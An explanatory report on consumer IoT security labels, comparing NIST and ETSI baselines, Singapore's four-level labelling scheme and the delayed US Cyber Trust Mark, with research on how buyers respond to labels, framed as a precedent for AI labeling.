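# IoT Security Labels and the US Cyber Trust Mark as Precedents for AI Labeling

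## Why connected devices carry security labels

A cybersecurity label is a mark or panel on a product's box or online shop page that gives buyers some information about how well the product resists attack. Governments and researchers have designed such labels mostly for the Internet of Things (IoT), household objects that connect to a network, such as cameras, smart speakers, baby monitors, door locks, and washing machines. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) runs a Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS). In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is setting up a voluntary label called the US Cyber Trust Mark, which does not yet appear on products in shops. A group at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) designed a different kind of label, modeled on the nutrition panel on food.

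The label covers an IoT product, which is a connected device together with the app and cloud service it needs to work. *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumer Internet of Things (IoT) Products* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a smart bulb. Without a network connection, the bulb still lights up in one color, but it needs the product's other parts to change color. An attacker who breaks into the app or cloud service may be able to reach the device and its data, so NIST wants the whole product to be securable. NIST's definition of an IoT product excludes ordinary computers, smartphones and routers.

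### What goes wrong without a label

A shopper comparing two cameras can see the price and picture quality, but not whether every unit ships with the same password or whether the manufacturer will still provide security updates in three years. Such details are often in a manual inside the box, where buyers find them only after paying. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, made this complaint in comments cited with approval in the FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), the order creating the Cyber Trust Mark. The order also draws on Consumer Reports research in which more than half of respondents did not feel informed about the security of the data their devices collect.

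Buyers who cannot tell a secure camera from an insecure one will not pay extra for the secure one. A manufacturer that spends money on security therefore cannot earn it back, and cheaper, less secure cameras outsell secure ones. Economists have described the same problem in the market for used cars.

Another problem, which better-informed shopping would not solve, is that much of the damage from a hijacked device falls on people who never bought it. A hijacked camera may keep working for its owner while the attacker adds it to a botnet, a network of compromised devices that one operator controls, and uses the botnet to flood a target with traffic until it fails (a distributed denial-of-service attack). The Mirai malware spread through devices with weak passwords or none. In October 2016, a Mirai attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, took down more than 80 sites, including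 Twitter, Netflix and PayPal. Comcast, citing figures from the equipment maker Nokia, told the FCC that attacks from insecure IoT devices had risen fivefold over 2022 and 2023.

A label can correct buyers' lack of information about security, but it does little directly to prevent harm to strangers, because even a fully informed buyer has no selfish reason to pay ten dollars more to keep someone else's website running. It can still help strangers indirectly. A password that keeps a voyeur out of a bedroom camera also keeps out the Mirai botnet, so buyers who choose security for their own sake also protect other people. NIST tries to strengthen this effect slightly by recommending that the public information behind a label explain the risks to others, including botnets, as well as the risks to the owner.

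Security labels protect other people only where their interests match the buyer's. A voluntary label also misses the worst products, because an insecure camera can still be sold cheaply without one. A legal minimum for every device on sale, or liability for the manufacturer, addresses harm to others much more directly.

### Three kinds of label on one camera

Security labels come in three formats, which differ in how much they tell the buyer. A trust mark appears only on products that met a stated minimum. A graded label shows which of several levels a product reached. A descriptive label lists the product's practices and lets the buyer judge them.

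The Larkview is a hypothetical indoor camera. Each unit has its own password. The manufacturer promises automatic updates until the end of 2030, encrypts video sent to its cloud, and shares customers' viewing habits with advertisers. In this example, the Larkview meets the US minimum and reaches the second of Singapore's four levels.

In the United States, the camera's box would carry the Cyber Trust Mark next to a QR code that links to an entry in a public registry. The buyer could use the entry to check how long security support lasts and how to set up the camera safely, according to the news report *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The mark itself shows only that the camera passed, so a much more secure camera would carry the same mark.

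In Singapore, the label would show Level 2, and a buyer could see at a glance that a competing device at Level 4 ranks higher. The buyer would have to look up how the levels differ.

CMU's design would put a short panel on the box and a longer version online. The panel would list automatic updates until 2030, how passwords and logins work, what video and audio the camera records and why, where the data go, and who receives them. Of the three boxes, only this one would list the advertisers among the recipients. It is also the only one without an overall judgment of the product, so the label works only if shoppers understand the entries. CMU's researchers ran experiments with buyers to study whether they do.

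The label's format partly determines who judges whether a device is secure enough. Experts decide in advance how much security a trust mark requires, while a descriptive label leaves each buyer to decide alone in the shop, probably in a hurry.

In Executive Order 14028, of May 12, 2021, President Biden told NIST to identify criteria for a consumer labeling program and said the criteria should reflect "increasingly comprehensive levels of testing and assessment". That wording seems to favor a graded label, but NIST recommended a trust mark, which it calls a "binary label", with a link or scannable code for people who want more information. NIST wanted a label that people could use without specialist knowledge, and it found no single agreed way to define higher tiers. A tier might reflect the riskiness of the device type, the riskiness of its use, or the rigor of the testing. NIST left that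 decision to the scheme owner, the organization that would run the program.

NIST also recognized that a pass mark could mislead buyers. It advised giving them access to a statement that labeled products are not necessarily more secure than unlabeled ones. The manufacturer of an unlabeled product may never have applied for a label.

### What a camera has to do to pass

All of these labels except purely descriptive ones need a baseline standard, a published set of minimum requirements against which someone assesses the product. NIST says it published a draft of the American standard in August 2021 and a discussion paper that December, then issued its recommended criteria on February 4, 2022. Its staff started with an older NIST baseline for IoT devices in general and adapted it to home devices, using public comments and a review of real break-ins. For example, strangers had watched families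 through baby monitors, and hackers had used a smart thermometer in a fish tank to reach sensitive databases on the same network.

In September 2022, NIST republished the criteria, with small refinements, as NISTIR 8425, *Profile of the IoT Core Baseline for Consumer IoT Products* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2022). The report sets out ten outcomes, of which the first six concern the product and the last four concern the company that develops it. The examples below apply them to a home camera.

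| Outcome | What NIST wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset identification | The product has a unique identity and keeps an inventory of its parts | The app lists the camera and the hub it connects through |
| Product configuration | Authorized people, and nobody else, can change settings or restore a secure default | The owner resets the camera before selling it |
| Data protection | Data in storage and in transit stay safe from unauthorized access, disclosure and change | The camera encrypts video before sending it |
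| Interface access control | Only authorized people, services and components get in | Logging in takes a unique password and a second proof of identity |
| Software update | Every component can receive, verify and install updates | The camera installs security patches automatically |
| Cybersecurity state awareness | The product records information that helps to detect an incident | A time-stamped log shows which commands the camera received |
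| Documentation | The developer keeps security records throughout the product's life | A file states how long support will last, and on what terms |
| Information and query reception | The developer can receive reports and answer questions | Researchers have an address for reporting bugs |
| Information dissemination | The developer alerts customers and others | Owners get an email after a breach |
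| Product education and awareness | The developer teaches customers to use the product securely | Instructions explain how to change the password |

Four of the ten concern the company's conduct, which a laboratory can't verify by inspecting the camera. Fagan and colleagues expect the developer to support them with assertions and evidence. The break-ins show why these four are included. Some makers of baby monitors had failed to respond when people reported the flaws.

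NIST's criteria also specify outcomes rather than methods. A developer must ensure that each component "protects data it stores via secure means", but may choose the means. NIST's reason is that products vary enormously and technology changes, so a list of approved techniques would become outdated. But nobody can test an outcome until someone turns it into a procedure with a definite pass and fail, and NIST left that job to the scheme owner too. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an October 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the proposed security controls and the methods for testing them were still unsettled more than four years after NIST issued the criteria in February 2022.

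Other countries have mostly built on a European standard, EN 303 645. Its current version is *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), published by ETSI, a European standards organization for telecommunications and related technology. Singapore's CLS draws on the standard, and *Consumer IoT*, a guidance page from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, refers manufacturers who follow the standard to the agency's own IT Security Label.

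Much of EN 303 645 overlaps with NIST's ten outcomes. It has 13 security headings, and the first three are more direct than anything in NIST's list: no universal default passwords, a way to manage vulnerability reports, and updated software. ETSI concentrates on the device and its interactions with associated services, while NIST also applies its criteria to the app and the cloud service. ETSI says the baseline is meant to stop "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses", such as guessable passwords, and does not focus on sophisticated or prolonged attacks, a limit that matters when interpreting any label based on the standard.

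ETSI also sorts its provisions into requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should"). A related specification, which ETSI issued in January 2024 under the same title and headings, requires manufacturers to encrypt sensitive personal data, such as a home camera's video stream, on its way to the cloud. It only recommends secure boot, in which the device verifies its own software. ETSI expects to turn more recommendations into requirements as products improve.

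The largest difference concerns privacy. ETSI has a separate data protection clause that requires manufacturers to tell consumers what personal data they process, for what purposes, for how long and who is involved, including advertisers. If the processing relies on consent, consumers must be able to withdraw it at any time. NIST's "data protection" outcome is narrower because it guards only against *unauthorized* access. The Larkview's manufacturer authorizes its own sharing with advertisers, so it could meet all ten NIST outcomes without telling anyone about the practice. ETSI's clause would require the manufacturer to disclose it.

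### Who checks the product, and who checks the checker

People often confuse the steps between the standard and the printed label. In testing, a laboratory puts the camera through a set procedure and records what happens. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body, after a review of the evidence, that the product meets the requirements. In the United States, a label administrator will decide this. Label administrators are private bodies that the FCC authorizes to review applications and grant the mark. In Singapore, CSA itself grants the label. Accreditation is an outside body's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a stated kind of work, so a laboratory's accreditation is evidence about the laboratory, not about the Larkview. NIST also lists a cheaper option, the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer itself declares that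 its product meets the requirements.

### How the three projects unfolded

Carnegie Mellon researchers published their label design in 2020. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October of that year, seven months before the White House asked NIST for labeling criteria. The Biden administration announced the US Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023, and Singapore updated its scheme that September. The FCC adopted rules for the US mark in March 2024, and they took effect in August.

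The American program then stalled. Its first Lead Administrator, the testing company UL, withdrew in December 2025. The Lead Administrator is the label administrator that also recommends standards, test procedures and label design to the FCC. On April 13, 2026, the FCC (2026) announced that the ioXt Alliance, an industry group, would replace UL. On October 27 the agency asked the public how it should run the program, and Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge of the rollout, has set a goal of getting labels onto products in 2027. People designing oversight for AI look to these projects because buyers can inspect an AI system no better than they can inspect a camera, and because device labeling has already had to work out criteria, testing arrangements and label formats. An AI trust mark, a proposed public mark showing that an AI system or its developer passed a stated assessment, would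 need all three.

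## What buyers learn from a label and how they respond

Carnegie Mellon's descriptive label leaves shoppers to judge the product themselves, so its designers had to work out which facts shoppers need and can understand. They first consulted 22 experts from companies, universities, government and non-profit groups. *Ask the Experts* (Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's reasons, and then answer again.

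In the first round, the researchers interviewed each expert for about an hour on what a buyer should know about a device. The experts named 47 items, including the device's sensors, the last date for security updates, and whether the manufacturer pays outsiders who report flaws. In the second round, they gave reasons for and against each item. In the third, they read those reasons, rated whether the item belonged on the label, and chose whether it should appear on the box or on a linked web page. To limit fatigue, each survey showed an expert only a third of the items, so a majority could mean four people out of seven. Majorities backed 30 items and rejected 17.

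The researchers treated these votes as advice. Some experts wanted to keep the names of companies that receive the data off the box, because the recipients change. But when the researchers showed mock camera boxes to 15 people who had bought smart devices, all 15 were worried about data sharing and sale, and eight counted the recipients among the most important facts. The researchers then put the recipients back on the box. The experts also wanted independent star ratings, which would have made the design partly a graded label, although one expert expected every company to find a way to get five stars. The researchers left the ratings out because nobody was rating devices on a large enough scale.

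All 15 people understood the label entries on the box, but they did not see "identifiable" stored data as risky, perhaps because a security camera needs to identify people to be useful. Four disliked having the rest of the label online because scanning a QR code in a shop is inconvenient.

### Which entries change buyers' minds

Understanding a label is different from acting on it. *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,371 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined buying a smart speaker or a smart light bulb with an acceptable price and the expected features. They saw a label with a single entry, such as a statement that the device gets no security updates, and a short explanation. They rated how the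 entry changed the risk and their willingness to buy, then did the same for two more entries. The survey covered 16 attributes, mostly at their best and worst values.

Selling data to third parties raised perceived risk the most, followed by having no access control, which lets anyone into the device, and then sharing data with third parties. The most reassuring entries were no cloud storage and no data sharing. The Larkview's sharing with advertisers would worry these buyers more than almost anything else on its panel.

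Label entries changed how risky people thought a device was more than they changed willingness to buy it. For example, 89% thought that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, made the device less risky. But 31% saw that benefit and were no more willing to buy the device, or were less willing. One person wondered what would happen when his wife or a guest wanted to use the speaker.

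Some entries misled people. Emami-Naeini and colleagues expected that an average of one month to fix a security flaw would reassure buyers, since industry guidelines allow a month for the most severe flaws, but 78% thought it made the device riskier. More than half of the people who saw that entry didn't know whether a month was long or short, and a few reasoned that a device needing patches must be badly made. The researchers advised leaving the patching time off the label. Five of the 125 people who saw "no security updates" concluded that the device must already be as secure as possible. A promise to use data only for the device's own functions also backfired, mostly because people did not believe it.

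These findings all come from hypothetical purchases in which participants saw only one label entry. On a real box, each entry competes with the others and with price and brand, so the researchers expected their survey to overstate the effects.

### Putting a price on a label

People can say in a survey that security matters without having to spend anything on it. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to give participants a financial stake in their answers. They recruited people interested in buying a smart device and told them that a well-known manufacturer would soon release "Model X" at $60. Participants would receive a discount coupon for it, and their answers would determine its size.

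The researchers measured the premium with a multiple price list, a table in which each row offers a choice between two products at stated prices. In the list below, the coupon for a speaker without security updates stays at $35, while the coupon for the same speaker with automatic updates shrinks. The last column shows the choices of an invented buyer who thinks the updates are worth $12.

| Coupon without updates | Coupon with automatic updates | Extra cost of updates | Buyer's choice |
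|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | $35 | $0 | Updates |
| $35 | $30 | $5 | Updates |
| $35 | $25 | $10 | Updates |
| $35 | $20 | $15 | No updates |
| $35 | $15 | $20 | No updates |
| $35 | $10 | $25 | No updates |

The buyer switches between the third and fourth rows, so the premium lies between $10 and $15. Participants knew that the researchers would draw one row at random and honor the choice in it, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. If this buyer exaggerated and chose updates in every row, they might have to pay $25 for something worth $12 to them. A buyer who understated the value might miss out on updates that were worth the extra money.

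In phase one, 130 people valued improvements to either a speaker or a smoke detector, one at a time. The largest premium, about $13, was for cloud storage that doesn't link the data to a person, compared with storage that does. The premium for automatic updates over none was about $12. There was no reliable premium for multi-factor authentication over an ordinary password, although people again agreed that it was safer.

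In phase two, 50 people compared three speakers that differed only in their labels. The most protective label listed multi-factor authentication, automatic updates, unlinked cloud storage, no data sharing, and data use only for the speaker's own functions. The least protective label had the worst value for each of these, and the third listed all five as "not disclosed". On average, people would pay $38.36 more for the speaker with the most protective label than for the one with the least protective, and $33.63 more than for the one with the "not disclosed" label. They would also pay $22.83 more for the "not disclosed" speaker than for the one with the least protective label.

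These premiums are inconsistent with each other. If each speaker had one fixed value to a buyer, the premium for no information over the worst label and the premium for the best label over no information would sum to the premium for the best label over the worst. They sum to $56.46, but people gave $38.36 when they compared the best and worst labels directly. The list may explain some of the gap, because it could not record a premium above $45. The five phase-one premiums for single improvements that correspond to the best and worst labels also sum to more than the direct comparison. They total about $62, which is more than the speaker cost.

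The purchase was also simulated. Model X did not exist, and the researchers explained this afterwards and paid everyone a $10 bonus. Participants believed the coupon was real, which makes their answers better evidence than ordinary survey answers, but nobody paid for a speaker. The 50 participants were also unusually well informed, because the researchers kept only people who had correctly answered every question about what the entries meant. In phase one, before seeing any definitions, 60% of people had misread "no access control", many thinking it meant that the manufacturer had no control over the device. The ranking of the three labels is probably sound, but the dollar amounts are much less reliable, so they are weak evidence that a shop could add $38 to the price of a $60 speaker.

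### Why a bad seller can keep quiet

According to a standard argument in economics, voluntary labels should be enough to inform buyers. Suppose a good camera, a mediocre one and a bad one are all sold without labels, and buyers offer a price based on average quality. The maker of the good camera adds a label to get a better price. Buyers then know that the unlabeled cameras are worse on average and offer less for them, so the maker of the mediocre camera adds a label too. Only the bad camera is left without a label, and buyers can infer that it is bad.

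The argument depends on buyers assuming the worst about a product when information is missing. Such buyers would value an undisclosed speaker no more than one with the least protective label, but the premium for the undisclosed speaker was $22.83. Fifteen of the 50 participants said they would assume that it was much like others on the market. The words "not disclosed" also drew attention to the missing information, so buyers might be even less suspicious of an ordinary box with no panel.

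The maker of a bad speaker therefore does worse with an honest label than with no label. *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers* (Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini, 2024) warns that a purely voluntary program may benefit bad manufacturers more than good ones. The paper's results don't support a claim that strong. In the same experiment, good manufacturers did $33.63 better with a label than without one, while bad manufacturers only kept the position they already had. But the experiment shows that a voluntary label can reward good products without exposing bad ones.

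Buyers might grow more suspicious of unlabeled products as labels spread. The researchers ran phase two in August 2021, when American smart speakers carried no such labels, so buyers could infer nothing about a particular manufacturer from a missing one. Once most cameras in a shop have a label, buyers could start to see a missing one as a bad sign. NIST recommends reminding buyers that an unlabeled product may be just as secure, which would slow that change.

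Emami-Naeini and colleagues at CMU want governments to move toward mandatory labels. They cite their price experiment and earlier voluntary disclosure schemes that faltered without regulation behind them. They also acknowledge drawbacks, citing estimates that labeling could cost a company from $4,000 to $700,000 and warning that a mandatory label full of technical entries could overwhelm shoppers. They say the United States and other countries prefer voluntary programs in order to put less pressure on the market.

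Making a label mandatory has different effects depending on the kind of label. If a government requires a descriptive label on every camera, insecure cameras can stay on sale as long as their labels disclose their faults. A trust mark appears only on products that pass, so requiring one would amount to banning those that fail. Singapore's compulsory label for routers comes close to this. The price experiment therefore supports compulsory disclosure of the kind CMU designed, but it is weaker evidence for a compulsory Cyber Trust Mark, which would need a separate argument for a legal minimum security standard.

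### A mark with only a QR code

People have long argued over how much to print beside the FCC's mark and its QR code. Cranor and colleagues describe substantial industry resistance to printing anything more. Some organizations say that packages don't have enough room and that printed information may go out of date. Some also want the label to cover only security, not privacy.

Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the minimal version in *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?*, a survey of 518 people who had bought IoT products. Participants looked at labels for three fictitious smart thermostats. The labels showed the mark with a QR code, the mark with a few important facts, or CMU's full panel. Half the participants first read a short explanation of the mark and the code.

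People strongly preferred the two fuller versions, and most correctly answered questions based on them. With the minimal version, they had to scan the code to learn anything beyond the fact that the product had passed, and few did. People given the explanation learned what the code was for but were only slightly more likely to scan it. Some found scanning inconvenient, and some worried that the code might be unsafe. Two products are also harder to compare on a phone screen than side by side on a shelf.

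To save space on packages, Cranor and colleagues at CMU would print less than they first proposed, leaving out what the mark already guarantees. If every product with the mark must have changeable passwords, for example, the box can leave out passwords and mention multi-factor authentication only if the product has it. They would also put the wording under or around the shield, perhaps with the QR code in the middle of the shield, and ask for more information on larger boxes. At a minimum, they want packages to disclose any camera or microphone. Smart thermostats and smoke alarms have sometimes contained microphones that their owners didn't expect.

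The objection that printed labels become outdated is harder to dismiss, because a company can change its data recipients or its software long after the box leaves the factory. The original CMU design addressed this by printing the software version and date on the panel, so that buyers could tell which version it described, and putting fuller details online. Some manufacturers have told the CMU group that they imagine switching on previously undisclosed sensors through a later software update. A printed list of sensors that included the dormant ones would at least warn buyers in advance.

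Buyer research supports CMU's case more strongly on privacy. Cranor and colleagues found that shoppers may be content with a simple sign that a device is secure, but want details about its sensors and where their data go, partly because they can act on them by covering a lens or moving a speaker. Official guidance has concentrated on security. *An Informative Security and Privacy "Nutrition" Label* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a review of more than 70 standards and guidelines for connected devices. On average, each security entry on the group's label appeared in about 20 of them, and each privacy entry in only five. A sensible approach would combine a trust mark for security, which experts find easier to measure, with a few descriptive lines on privacy.

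A web page that few shoppers open can still do some good, because journalists and consumer groups can read it and publicize what they find. One expert in the Delphi study argued that making a company list its open ports, the entry points through which other machines can connect, would encourage it to have fewer, even if no customer understood the list.

### What Dutch shoppers bought

The studies discussed so far come from the group that designed one of the labels, and they measure what people say or choose in an experiment. In *IoT Market Dynamics*, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) looked at real sales instead. The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond gave them its laboratory ratings of cameras, printers, smart speakers and smart watches. A leading Dutch online shop, which chose to stay anonymous, supplied monthly sales figures for 385 of the rated devices from January 2019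 to August 2023.

The security and privacy rating alone had no significant correlation with sales. But when the researchers controlled for factors including price, overall quality, customer ratings and the number of reviews, devices rated one standard deviation higher on security and privacy (about 1.5 points out of 10) sold 56% more. The difference was largest among cheap devices and shrank as prices rose. Devices for which the shop fully stated how long updates would last sold 69% more, but that result is significant only at a looser threshold than researchers normally use.

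Neither figure shows that security information caused anyone to buy, as Vetrivel and colleagues acknowledge, because they only observed the market and changed nothing in it. A well-run company might both maintain its software and advertise well, in which case its secure devices would sell well even to shoppers who never thought about security. Customers' ratings did not reliably match the laboratory's security ratings, so it is unclear whether buyers noticed the difference. Controlling for the number of reviews is also questionable, since a product gets reviews by selling. An experiment in which a shop showed labels to only some visitors would be much more convincing.

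The Dutch data provide stronger evidence on whether the information reached shoppers at all. In 2020, after the government intervened, sellers agreed to state how long smart devices would get updates. In 2023, the researchers found 417 product listings for devices sold by both the shop and Amazon's Dutch site. Only 18 of them, about 4%, had complete update information on both sites, and the two sites gave different update periods for all 18.

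## How a product earns and keeps the label in Singapore and the United States

A labeling scheme needs someone to check what buyers are told, partly because of contradictions like those between the two Dutch sites. Singapore and the United States both use laboratories for this, but require very different amounts of work from them.

### Singapore's four levels

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) sets out the current procedure in *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025). At every level, the manufacturer fills in a declaration of conformity and attaches evidence such as screenshots and process charts. A CSA-approved laboratory reviews the form and gives a reasoned verdict on each requirement. CSA then reviews the evidence and the verdicts and decides whether to grant the label.

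Level 1 covers only the first three headings of the European standard EN 303 645, on default passwords, reports of flaws and software updates. Level 2 covers all of the standard's mandatory requirements. Neither level requires a laboratory test, so the Larkview can get a Level 2 label without anyone outside the company switching a camera on, if its manufacturer documents convincingly how the factory gives each camera a separate password. CSA can take action later if the manufacturer's declaration turns out to be false. CSA told Cybersecurity Magazine that it keeps the scheme flexible, with self-declaration at the first two levels, to suit a wide range of manufacturers and avoid stifling innovation.

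At Level 3, the manufacturer must also show that it builds security into its design process and maintains it afterwards, and it must give the laboratory the firmware (the software built into the device), the phone apps and a list of software components. The laboratory uses automated tools to look for common programming errors, borrowed code with known flaws, malware, and passwords or keys written into the software. It also looks for apps that request access they don't seem to need, such as to the user's calendar. CSA expects all this to take three to five working days.

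Automated tools raise many false alarms, so the manufacturer and the laboratory must review the findings together. The manufacturer can fix a flaw, show that the product never uses the faulty code, or argue that the flaw is too hard to exploit. The laboratory assesses these arguments and scans the software again after any fix. CSA decides on exceptions case by case.

The laboratory tries to break into the product only at Level 4. It first reads the manual to see whether a user who knows nothing about security would end up with a safe setup. It then tests a working camera for the protections the manufacturer declared, a check that no lower level requires. Laboratories follow a fixed list of tests to stay consistent with each other. Each laboratory also sends the product random data to try to make it malfunction, and spends at least four days on attacks it designs itself. CSA uses the results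 of those attacks to update the fixed list.

The product passes if the laboratory finds no critical or significant vulnerabilities. The manufacturer also leaves one unit with CSA, which can examine it if someone reports a flaw later. Level 4 is still a modest standard. The whole evaluation should take no more than 15 working days, and CSA says only that a passing product should resist a "basic attacker". Laboratories generally don't have to attempt advanced attacks, such as using a laser to disrupt a chip.

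In Singapore, a label is valid for up to three years and the fee for Level 3 is $633, according to *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT (Level 3)* on GoBusiness, a government portal. The expiry date matters partly because the levels have changed. Digital Watch's *Singapore announces IoT cybersecurity labeling scheme* describes the original Level 2 as a sign that the manufacturer had followed security-by-design principles. Those principles are now part of Level 3. Someone comparing an old Level 2 label with a new one would have no reason to suspect that they stood for different requirements.

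### Routers and recognition abroad

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026). Not all of these labels were voluntary, because every home router sold in Singapore has to meet Level 1.

Singapore's government plans to raise the minimum for routers from Level 1 to Level 2 by the end of 2027. It considers Level 1 too weak against attacks that exploit poor encryption, authentication or storage of sensitive data. Router manufacturers will have to document more protections, but a laboratory will still only review the paperwork, without testing the routers.

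Singapore also has agreements with other countries so that manufacturers can avoid repeating assessments. Finland accepts only Levels 3 and 4 because its own label requires testing by an independent laboratory, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's FAQ. In return, Singapore treats the Finnish label as equivalent to Level 3.

South Korea's scheme has three levels, Lite, Basic and Standard, all of which require outside testing. Singapore accepts Basic and above as equivalent to its own Level 3 under an agreement described in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. UL's *Singapore Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme CLS Certification* lists Germany as another partner. UL, the first Lead Administrator of the American program, is also one of Singapore's approved laboratories.

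### From laboratory to label in the United States

The American mark has only one level. To get it, a manufacturer must have the product tested in a laboratory and then apply to a label administrator, under the FCC's 2024 rules in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR, *Internet Transparency for Consumers*, 2026).

The laboratory must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, for the kinds of product it will test. The FCC must recognize the body that accredits it, and that body must reassess the laboratory at least every two years. The Lead Administrator must also recognize the laboratory itself. The rules exclude laboratories that appear on any of several US national security lists or that a foreign adversary owns or controls.

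A manufacturer's own laboratory can apparently qualify if it gets the same accreditation and recognition. The FCC's 2024 order covers in-house laboratories as well as independent ones and those run by label administrators. The regulations are less clear, because they define a testing laboratory as an accredited third party and set no separate conditions for in-house testing. In *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* (Collins, 2026), an interview for a smart-home industry group, Grace Burkard of the ioXt Alliance says that third-party laboratories will test the app and cloud service as well as the device. Singapore's Level 3 scan covers only the firmware and the phone apps.

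The manufacturer submits its test results with an application to a label administrator. It declares under penalty of perjury that the product meets the program's requirements and that it has taken every reasonable measure to make the product securable. It also promises to look for critical vulnerabilities and fix them promptly until a published date. The rules forbid it from disclaiming these commitments elsewhere, such as in a user agreement.

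Laboratories and administrators must both have controls against conflicts of interest. The eCFR text is most specific about administrators, which may be industry groups with their own members. An administrator can't move favored applicants ahead of others or give non-members' applications extra scrutiny. It may pay an outside laboratory for testing, but it must review the results and make the decision itself.

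Administrators still have a more basic conflict of interest, because they charge fees to the manufacturers whose products they judge. The rules do not stop a manufacturer from choosing the administrator it expects to be most lenient. The main protections are that the FCC can review any administrator's decision and that administrators must retest some of the products they approve.

An approved product gets the mark, the QR code and a registry entry. The entry includes setup advice, the end date of security support and the names of the administrator and the laboratory, and it states whether updates are automatic. If the manufacturer offers no support, the entry must include a warning to buyers. The required fields don't cover who receives customers' data, so the Larkview's advertisers would not appear unless the FCC added a field for them.

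The authorization covers only units identical to the tested sample, apart from changes that the FCC permits. It lasts until it is revoked or surrendered, or until an end date that the FCC sets. Administrators must carry out post-market surveillance by testing samples of approved products after they go on sale. If a product fails, the administrator immediately tells the manufacturer and the FCC, and reports within 30 days on what the manufacturer did about it.

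Outside complaints can also trigger an investigation. If the FCC finds a complaint justified, it can give the manufacturer 20 days to investigate and explain what the company will do about future production and units already in homes. The FCC can end a product's authorization for false statements or if the product no longer conforms. Administrators can't take enforcement action themselves.

### Where a laboratory has to test the product

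The table compares what each label requires.

| Label | What the manufacturer provides | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Level 1 | Declaration and evidence for three requirements | Reviews the paperwork |
| Singapore Level 2 | Declaration and evidence for all mandatory requirements of EN 303 645 | Reviews the paperwork |
| Singapore Level 3 | The same, plus evidence about its development process and the product's software | Also scans the firmware and phone apps |
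| Singapore Level 4 | The same, plus working units | Also checks the declared protections and tries to break in |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | The product for testing, then an application with sworn declarations | Tests the device, app and cloud service |

A more detailed label can have less testing behind it. The Larkview could get Level 2 in Singapore on documents alone, while the plainer American mark would require a laboratory test. The FCC has not settled the test procedures, so nobody can say yet whether the American test will be harder to pass than Singapore's Level 3 scan.

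### How the American program stalled

The FCC chose UL Solutions as Lead Administrator on December 4, 2024, and conditionally approved 11 label administrators (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window*, 2026). UL sent the agency recommendations on the technical requirements and label design in June 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (*FCC Opens Application Window for New Cyber Trust Mark Program Lead Administrator*, 2026).

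By then FCC Chairman Brendan Carr was concerned about UL's ties to China, and the agency examined them in a national security review. The program's rules disqualify an administrator for some such ties. For example, an administrator can't be affiliated with a company on the national security lists, and an ownership stake of more than 10% counts as affiliation. The Lead Administrator also decides which laboratories may test products, so a compromised one could do serious damage.

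The technology blog Techdirt rejected the concern in *Brendan Carr's Baseless Xenophobia Derails New FCC 'Internet Of Things' (IOT) Device Security Standards* (2025). Techdirt accepts that many connected devices are made in China, often poorly, and raise national security concerns, but it objects that Carr's suspicion of UL was holding up a program meant to make such devices more secure.

In November 2025, as the review neared its end, Mike Bergman of the Consumer Technology Association expected the FCC to seek comments on technical requirements "relatively soon" (Friedman, 2025, *Consumer tech group anticipates next steps in IoT cyber labeling program*). Instead, UL withdrew on December 19. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* attributes the withdrawal partly to Carr's concerns.

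The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) describes UL's replacement as an independent, US-based non-profit. Despite the concern about China, the FCC kept UL's recommendations, which its staff were still reviewing in April 2026, ten months after receiving them.

A new Lead Administrator could not start the program alone. In August 2026 the FCC conditionally approved two more label administrators, but they cannot yet grant the mark, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026). They first need accreditation specific to the program, and they can apply for it only after the FCC sets up an accreditation program with recognized accrediting bodies. They must obtain it no later than six months after the FCC's standards and test procedures take effect. Until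 the FCC settles those standards, the program may produce no labels even if administrators and manufacturers are willing to take part.

The FCC provides no money. Administrators have to share the Lead Administrator's costs, and they can't process applications or charge manufacturers for doing so until they have full approval. CTIA Certification, one of the original 11 administrators, withdrew in August 2025.

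### What the FCC proposes now

A main question in the FCC's notice of October 27, 2026 is how often manufacturers should have to renew the mark. A stakeholder committee recommended every five years, to limit the burden on manufacturers. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* reports that the FCC bureau in charge prefers every three years, because it fears that labels would otherwise fall behind new threats. To renew, a manufacturer would have to show that the product meets the current requirements, including any the FCC has added since the last certification.

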